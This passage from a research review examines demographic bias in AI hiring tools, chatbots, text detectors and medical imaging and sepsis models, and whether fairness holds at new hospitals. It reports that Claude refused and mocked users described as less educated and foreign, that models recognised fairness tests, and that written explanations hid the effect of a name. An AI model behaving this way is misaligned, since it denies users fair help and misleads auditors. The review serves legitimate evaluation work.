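Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those statements. Details from Palantir, a data analysis company, produced gaps in the same direction.

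This is a failure outside test conditions, like a tumour detector failing at a new hospital. The earlier studies' results were correct for the short prompts they used. An employer's prompt is a different kind of input, but changing the name should still not change the answer, so this is a case of covariate shift.

Differences in acceptance rates may partly explain the change. With simple prompts, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few résumés are close to its threshold, so a small effect from a name rarely changes the decision. With realistic prompts, acceptance rates fell to between 40% and 83%, which probably left more borderline candidates. If so, the added details partly revealed an influence that names already had. This would also explain why the top-10% rule brought the gap back, but Karvonen and Marks did not test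 this explanation.

The direction of the gap matters for how people test and repair these systems. A test only for lower interview rates among Black or female candidates would have passed all of these models. An employer who assumed the models were biased against those candidates and raised their scores would have widened the gap. The employer here had not asked for a preference, and its size depended on text unrelated to the candidate. Both facts count against it, even for people who might defend a preference that offsets discrimination elsewhere.

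The models' explanations did not reveal the effect of the name. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years of increasingly responsible experience and an engineering degree. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a manager who saw only one would have had no reason to object.

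Removing names would not solve the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks omitted names and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models given 620 résumés without names correctly identified the intended ethnic background from the remaining text about 76% of the time.

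Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal calculations. While a model processes text, it represents each part as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then replaced v with:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. The edit also reduced the gap in the college test.

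The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also changed how many people the models accepted. With realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap by moving one group to the other's rate would change the overall rate by only 6 points, so the edit must have affected decisions in some other way too. An employer would need to check that the edited model still selected suitable people.

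The prompts were still simpler than real hiring. They had no detailed job descriptions, covered one line of work and compared only two races and two genders. The study is therefore evidence that a reassuring result can fail to hold under different conditions, but weaker evidence that any particular employer's software favours Black or female applicants.

### Hiring tests on newer models

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models they tested to favour White names or men. The later models either had no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, and most favoured women.

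| Model | Release | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1, favours White names | 1.9, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None detected | 5.8, favours women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0, favours Black names | 0.8, favours women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 1.0, favours Black names | 0.6, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None detected | None detected |
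| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6, favours Black names | 0.7, favours women |

They suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. The table fits this only loosely, because it includes only one model from 2023, and GLM-5.1, the newest model, has one of the larger racial gaps.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. To check that their method could detect gaps, they added artificial ones to the medical rankings. The method recovered a large gap of 0.5 rank positions well but was unreliable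 for gaps of 0.1 or less. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured.

These results are encouraging for short prompts. Neither study repeated Karvonen and Marks's test, which combined details about company culture, instructions against bias and a strict limit on interviews, so neither shows whether current models would pass it.

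The direction of a gap can also depend on the decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for him. An employer who checked only the shortlist would conclude that the software favoured women. Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap when they made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them several years old, to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions differed in wording as well as names, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for instance, and a separate test suggested that such wording accounted for a large part of the gap.

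Recent language models still show bias against speakers of African American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about people in short texts. When names signaled race, all 19 rated Black people as more hireable than White people, by an average of 3 percentage points. But when dialect was the signal, all 19 rated speakers of African American English as less hireable, by an average of 30 points.

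Törnberg thinks developers may have corrected the form of bias that is easiest to test for. The pattern fits this explanation, as does Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but he did not train any models to check it. The dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs of texts, which he wrote to include many features of the dialect. A real applicant might use fewer in a cover letter, and the gap would then probably be smaller.

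*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger gaps when a model compares two texts than when it judges each alone. Naming the dialect widened the gaps further, which conflicts with earlier findings that models are more careful when a prompt mentions a group openly.

### Patients with the same symptoms

In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested the medical decisions of language models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details, and collected over 1.7 million answers. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, TechTarget reports, and one of the 32 versions gave no information about the patient's background.

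The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. Unnecessary procedures carry risks, and an unnecessary psychiatric referral may be distressing.

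The method assumes that the changed detail should not matter, which is less certain for some details than others. A doctor might reasonably consider homelessness when deciding where a patient can recover. It is much harder to see why a high income should make a scan more useful.

Young and Matthews, by contrast, found no bias in pain treatment. They tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 56 cases with patients of four races and two sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a reliable difference, and any difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. Their opioid results are less precise because their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. The same patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's, though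 some of this gap may come from differences in how the researchers ran the models.

The two studies are compatible, because Young and Matthews did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation and asked about only one kind of treatment. Bias can also differ between models and tasks within a single country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, reports that Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication.

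### Worse answers for some users

The person asking the question can also be the one treated worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions with known answers, which let them measure accuracy as well as differences in treatment. The table gives their results for 1,000 science questions, with user descriptions that differed mainly in country and education.

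| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

For Claude, lower education reduced accuracy by about 2 points for the American and 25 for the Iranian. Testing nationality and education separately would have missed most of this effect. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama's fell by 21 points with a description of a highly educated American, so any extra text seems to have reduced its accuracy. Its lower score for the less educated Iranian is therefore weak evidence of bias.

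Some of Claude's errors were refusals. It refused 10.9% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, and 3.6% when given no description of the user. Without a description, it explained that nuclear bombs release much of their energy as heat, but it told a user described as a less educated Russian that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

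The descriptions were often caricatures. In one, a Russian user says "book learning not my strong", but real users seldom introduce themselves like this before asking about science. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect. However, some chatbots now store details about their users and add them to later conversations, which makes the set-up less artificial than it was. Developers have replaced all three models, so the figures do not show how current models behave, but they are a reason to test them.

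All the questions were in English, so the results don't establish accuracy in other languages, such as Farsi or Russian. Testing those languages requires translating each question, and a poor translation can lower a model's score as much as a poor grasp of the language can. If a model scores lower in one of them, someone who speaks that language needs to check the result.

### Detectors that flag non-native writers

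Teachers and publishers use detectors to judge whether a language model wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays written by people. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that the detectors were almost perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Of those 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

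The two sets of essays came from different sources, so this comparison alone can't show that language caused the gap. Liang and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to reword the same essays. When it made the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though the essays now contained AI-written text. When it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. The likely reason is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Text from language models tends to be predictable, and so does text by people with small vocabularies.

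These error rates are for detectors from 2023. A newer product may use other signals or be trained on text from more non-native writers, so a school would need that product's own false positive rate for non-native writers.

### Whether a name is a fair test

Critics can object that names are a strange way to signal a group, since they also suggest class, age and immigration history. *AgentFairBench* (2026) treats its results for Hispanic names as unsuitable for conclusions about race because such names also suggest that someone is an immigrant. Stating race outright is even less natural, since few people do so in a job application or a question to a chatbot.

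In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of signal for a user's race matters. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and indicated the user's race by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. For each signal, they recorded how the answers differed from those to the same question without a signal, then measured how closely the patterns of difference matched across signals.

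Different lists of names produced almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99, so the result did not depend on a few unusual names. But the correlation between African American English and the other signals for Black users averaged only 0.49. Changing the kind of signal altered the answers more than changing the race it indicated. Names and past conversations produced little or no gap between Black and White users, while dialect and direct statements often produced one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap varied.

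The objection therefore holds for general claims. A test that varies names measures how a model responds to names, and finding no gap is little evidence about how it responds to dialect. The objection is weaker against tests of hiring software, because real résumés have names on them, and an applicant who loses an interview over a name is harmed whether the model responded to race, class or something else.

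Models can often detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models sets of applications that were identical apart from the name, and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models had ranked all the applicants equally, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications. When the researchers hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. An obvious test is an unusual input, and a model's behaviour on it may not carry over to ordinary use.

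The choice of test can also change which model looks least biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests on ten leading models. The tests detected bias but generally did not agree on which models had more of it. They agreed slightly on age bias, but that agreement disappeared under a stricter analysis.

This limits what buyers can learn from a system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Hofmann and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers commonly tested for open racism but not for the covert kind that dialect reveals. A bias score in a system card is useful to an employer or hospital only if the card also gives the prompts, signals and decisions behind it, and these resemble the intended use.

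## Re-testing medical models at new hospitals

A hospital can check whether a medical model suits its patients by running the finished model on their records and comparing the output with what doctors later found. This is called external validation, and it is much closer to real use than a benchmark or an invented prompt. But the result can be hard to explain, because the new hospital may differ from the old one in its patients, equipment and definition of the disease.

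### How often researchers re-test

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise the standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 of the studies tested a model on data from a centre that had not contributed to its training. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and a quarter of the drops were larger than 11.8 points. In the 19 studies that measured calibration, the median calibration error rose from 0.08 on familiar data to 0.17 under changed conditions, such as a different make of scanner.

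The review included only studies that reported explanations for a model's answers or estimates of its uncertainty, so the share of about one in three may not hold for medical AI in general. The drop for the 51 untested models is unknown.

Data from a second hospital can be hard to get. More than half of the ultrasound studies used a single public collection from two sites, or data derived from it. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Researchers often reuse the datasets from these competitions for years. The median task had data from one centre. About 70% of tasks used American data, and 1% used African data.

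### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies health record software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted its sepsis model. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and hospitals can have it raise an alert above a chosen score. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off these alerts during the pandemic. Epic built the first version of the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that Epic's fact sheet gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

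Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, re-tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63.

Part of the difference came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins.

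The Michigan team also discarded scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered them, the order could raise the patient's score. Counting that score would credit the model with detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

The first version of Epic's model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both different patients and a different measure,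 and the published numbers do not show how much each contributed. The Michigan measure is still the relevant one for a hospital that wants earlier warnings.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic replied that a higher threshold, which would reduce false positives, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would mean fewer alerts, but it would not change the AUROC.

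### Re-tests of the later version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

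| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results matched the developer's figures. The second version also outperformed the first at every site, where the first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But hospitals could not safely use each other's settings. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, even after local tuning. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but Oregon's alerts were correct more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

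Staff would still face many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts at these thresholds for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases.

Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed each group's rate of sepsis. However, their audit compared scores and AUROCs, not error rates at the alert threshold.

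Another re-test shows that a model's measured accuracy can depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They then checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

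The choice of patients can have a larger effect. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital comparing its result with a vendor's therefore has to use the same definition and the same kinds of visit.

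### Whether fairness carries over

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether models that are fair at one hospital stay fair at others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a single Boston hospital, one for each combination of four tasks, four patient groupings, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, and to judge whether an X-ray showed no problem. The groupings were by age, race, sex, and race and sex together. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

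They measured fairness as the gap between two groups in how often the models missed illness. This is the gap in false negative rates for the three diseases and in false positive rates for "no finding", where a false positive means that a model labeled a sick patient as having nothing wrong.

On new X-rays from the Boston hospital, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Methods such as group DRO could close an age gap of 20 points for enlarged hearts with little loss of AUROC. But fairer models were often worse in other ways. For "no finding", models with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps between groups, as one would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

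Models with higher AUROCs in Boston also tended to have higher AUROCs on the other collections, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, the age gap in Boston predicted the age gap elsewhere almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by race and sex, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had negative correlations and three had positive ones below 0.5. The results involving race compare only two hospitals, because Stanford's was the only other collection that recorded race.

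For example, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford missed illness about equally often in men and women there. At the Boston hospital, the rate of these false positives rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A buyer could not have told from the Stanford results that the model would get worse for women than for men.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much demographic information each model encoded. They froze each disease model and trained a new final step to guess the patient's group from the model's internal list of numbers. The guesses were generally good, and models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger error gaps in Boston. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations for which the paper gives figures.

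This offered a way to choose a model without data from the next hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and grouping, picking the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method by this measure was DANN, in which a second model predicts the patient's group from the disease model's internal numbers, and the disease model is trained to make those predictions fail.

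A plausible reason is that the link between group and disease varies between hospitals. A model that relies on age as a shortcut may make errors at a hospital where age and illness are linked differently. But the rule holds only on average, and a model can encode a patient's age without using it. Removing the information would be a mistake for some conditions, because sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example. Yang and colleagues also note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation and relied on developers' own assessments. On their evidence, an assessment at one hospital cannot establish that a model will be fair at another.

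### Why a correction can fail elsewhere

A model's false positive rate for a group depends on what the inputs look like for members of that group who don't have the condition. If those inputs look the same at a second hospital, the rate stays the same, even if the group is larger there or the condition more common. The same is true of the false negative rate and members who do have the condition. A correction that equalises these rates across groups at the first hospital will then also equalise them at the second. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found that this assumption of similar inputs can fail in several ways at once in real hospitals.

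Researchers trained a model on photographs of skin conditions from clinics in two American states. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about one percentage point on American cases and almost 13 points on cases from Colombia. To find out what had changed, the researchers first compared the patients' age and sex, and found that the Colombian patients were older. After they reweighted the data to match on age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency. When they matched on condition as well, the images still differed. For example, older women with one type of growth typically had five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States.

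Their second example comes from intensive care at a single Boston hospital. The researchers tested a model on patients in cardiac units after it had been trained on patients in general units to predict who would stay longer than three days. In both kinds of unit, accuracy differed by about seven points between the best-served and worst-served age groups, but those groups changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac units.

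Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it grew to 11.4 points, and the largest gap in error rates rose from about 5 points to 16. The adjustment compensated for the model's errors in the general units, but its errors in the cardiac units were different because patients there had different illnesses and treatments.

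The earlier example of two clinics with different scanners shows the same effect. B's scanner added 0.5 to every score, so raising group B's threshold from 1.5 to 2 removed the error gaps. If B's clinic later buys the same scanner as A's, B's scores fall by 0.5. With B's threshold still at 2, the system misses 50% of B's sick patients, compared with 31% of A's. If the threshold had stayed at 1.5, the two groups would have had equal error rates after the scanner change.

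A hospital could avoid this by redoing the correction with data from its own patients, which requires labelled cases from every group. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where developers expect to release a model.

### Equal ranking and unequal false alarms

It also helps to know whether a gap in error rates arises because the model ranks one group's patients poorly, which no threshold can fix, or only because its scores run higher for one group, as in the two clinics. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens in chest X-ray models.

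The researchers trained a simple final step on each of nine published image models for each of 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model used the same threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in data held back for that purpose. Two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had records of patients' race, so the researchers compared the race groups with the highest and lowest results within each.

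| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Typical AUROC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

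The false positive gaps are well established, at least in Boston. The AUROC result is weaker than the zeros suggest, because the test could easily have missed a gap of 0.06. At Stanford, the typical AUROC gap was about what chance would produce, but in Boston it was somewhat larger. Equal ranking across groups is therefore plausible, but the study did not prove it.

In Boston, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the highest rate of missed illnesses in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as chance would produce. This happens when a model gives one group lower scores than another. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and caught 50% and 70% of cases, respectively. The pattern was weaker at Stanford, where it appeared in 48 models, compared with 39 expected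 by chance.

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the test patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. This result is misleading because the hospitals had different mixes of patients, which made a difference between hospitals look like one between races.

Training on more balanced data did not reduce the gaps. The researchers trained further image models, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each race category, and 75 of the 78 resulting disease models still had significant false positive gaps. The typical gap was 9.6 points with balanced data and 8.9 with the ordinary mix. Even an image model with random, untrained values led to gaps of 9.3 points. However, only the first stage of training used balanced data, and the final step still used the ordinary mix of patients. The result agrees with Alloula and colleagues' finding that balancing by race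 had little effect on two large X-ray models.

These findings are compatible with the work on encoded demographic information. Yang and colleagues measured error rates using the same threshold for every group, so the gaps they found may partly come from the model giving one group higher scores. A model that can detect a patient's group could shift that group's scores without ranking its members any worse. Both studies also use the same main hospitals, and neither shows what would happen in a country with different patients and records.

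For age, however, 64 of the 117 models had significant gaps in AUROC within hospitals, so changing the threshold could not fully fix those models. They may need better training data or clearer images for the age groups in which they rank patients badly.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that a hospital that finds a race gap should check the model's threshold before paying to retrain it. Checking the threshold would be quick and cheap. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients in Boston would catch more of their illnesses but would also cause more false alarms. However, the researchers did not test this idea, and there are several objections to it.

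Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for a single threshold. Their argument applies if a given score means the same risk in both groups. If the scores understate the risk for Hispanic patients, a lower threshold for those patients would correct the mistake, so a hospital would first have to check calibration in each group. Most of the labels came from radiologists' reports, and if radiologists overlook more illness in one group, the calibration check will contain the same error.

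Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to match can "level down", making a model worse for some patients without making it better for others. A hospital could close the gap in Boston, and so satisfy the fairness measure, just by missing more illness in White patients.

Thresholds for small groups are hard to set. If a hospital has 50 sick patients from a group and chooses the threshold that catches 80% of them, the true figure for future patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. A setting that works in one place may also do harm in another, as Schrouff and colleagues' cardiac units show. Many hospitals also lack reliable records of race, and a patient may belong to more than one category.

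Some gaps have causes that a hospital can address without using race. Portable X-ray machines usually take pictures from the front, which makes the heart look larger, and groups may differ in how often they have these X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by using a separate threshold for each X-ray view. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with the same view in their own data, 102 of the 117 models still had significant false positive gaps. Adjusting for the view is therefore a sensible first step, but it is unlikely to be enough.

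The case for separate thresholds is strongest where a hospital has confirmed that the model's scores understate one group's risk, has enough labelled patients to choose a threshold for that group, and will keep checking that threshold. A vendor that ships the same race-specific thresholds to every customer would meet none of these conditions.

### A foundation model and radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' error gaps between demographic groups with those of CheXzero, a foundation model, meaning a large model that users can apply to many tasks without training it for each. CheXzero learned from Boston X-rays and their accompanying reports, without separate disease labels. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with AUROCs of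 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But the gaps between groups in how often it missed diagnoses were larger than the radiologists' gaps, especially between White men and Black women.

CheXzero also encoded much more about patients than radiologists could see. On a balanced set of 480 X-rays, a classifier trained on the model's internal representations identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Three other radiologists guessed patients' race from the same X-rays only slightly better than chance.

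The comparison is useful because the radiologists and the model read the same X-rays, so harder images for one group cannot alone explain why the model's gaps were larger. The size of the gaps is much less certain. Black patients supplied about 5% of Stanford's full collection. At that rate, they would account for roughly 36 of the 666 test images, and only some of those would show any one condition. The paper's tiny p-values do little to reduce this uncertainty, since they seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same images. The model also used one chosen threshold, and another might have produced different gaps.

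In Boston, CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps between demographic groups than a conventional model trained on disease labels, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on datasets from other places. A buyer who chose the fairer model based on the Boston results would often have chosen the less fair one for use elsewhere.

### Groups that nobody recorded

All these tests compare groups that people specified beforehand, such as women or patients over 80. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used software to look for groups instead. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in Stanford X-rays. For each image, they combined the model's prediction with a list of numbers from CLIP, a general image model, and sorted similar images into 15 clusters.

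Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details. The model detected between 10% and 98% of enlarged hearts, depending on the cluster, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. Many clusters had recognisable features. One, in which the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, contained many heavy men. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. X-ray view and medical equipment usually distinguished the clusters better than sex or race did.

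The comparison exaggerates the advantage of the new method, because the software used the model's own predictions to form the clusters. The least accurate cluster consisted almost entirely of images that the model had labeled positive, so the model was bound to detect nearly every enlarged heart there and to be wrong about nearly every normal one. Such a cluster may be useful as a list of uncertain cases for a doctor to check, but it does not reveal a neglected kind of patient. The clusters of heavy men and of patients with pacemakers are more informative, because someone can look for the cause of the errors.

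Bissoto and colleagues tried to fix the pacemaker problem by training with group DRO, using membership in that cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

In their ordinary comparison by race, the model caught 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 47% overall, and it wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients' normal X-rays and 6% overall. The AUROC was 0.86 for both, which again suggests that the model gives Black patients' X-rays higher scores. But in Lotfinia and colleagues' tests at the same hospital, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 of the 117 models. The direction of the gap depends on the model and the disease, so a hospital that adjusted every threshold for Black patients in the same direction would widen some of its gaps.

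## Audits of scoring systems in health care and welfare

Researchers who re-test a medical model at a new hospital check how well it predicts the outcome its developers chose. An audit of records can also show whether that outcome was the right one to predict. Auditors collect the scores a system gave people, find out what later happened to them, and compare groups at the same score. If people who score 70 are sicker in one group than in another, and a hospital helps everyone above 70, then people in the first group must on average be sicker to get help. Audits cover real people and decisions, unlike paired-input experiments, but auditors can compare only what somebody recorded.

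### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who most need them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a widely used product at one large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

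The software calculated a risk score for each patient from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the program for their other patients in the top 45%.

The researchers compared these scores with the patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score, so the gap did not come only from how often doctors recorded a diagnosis.

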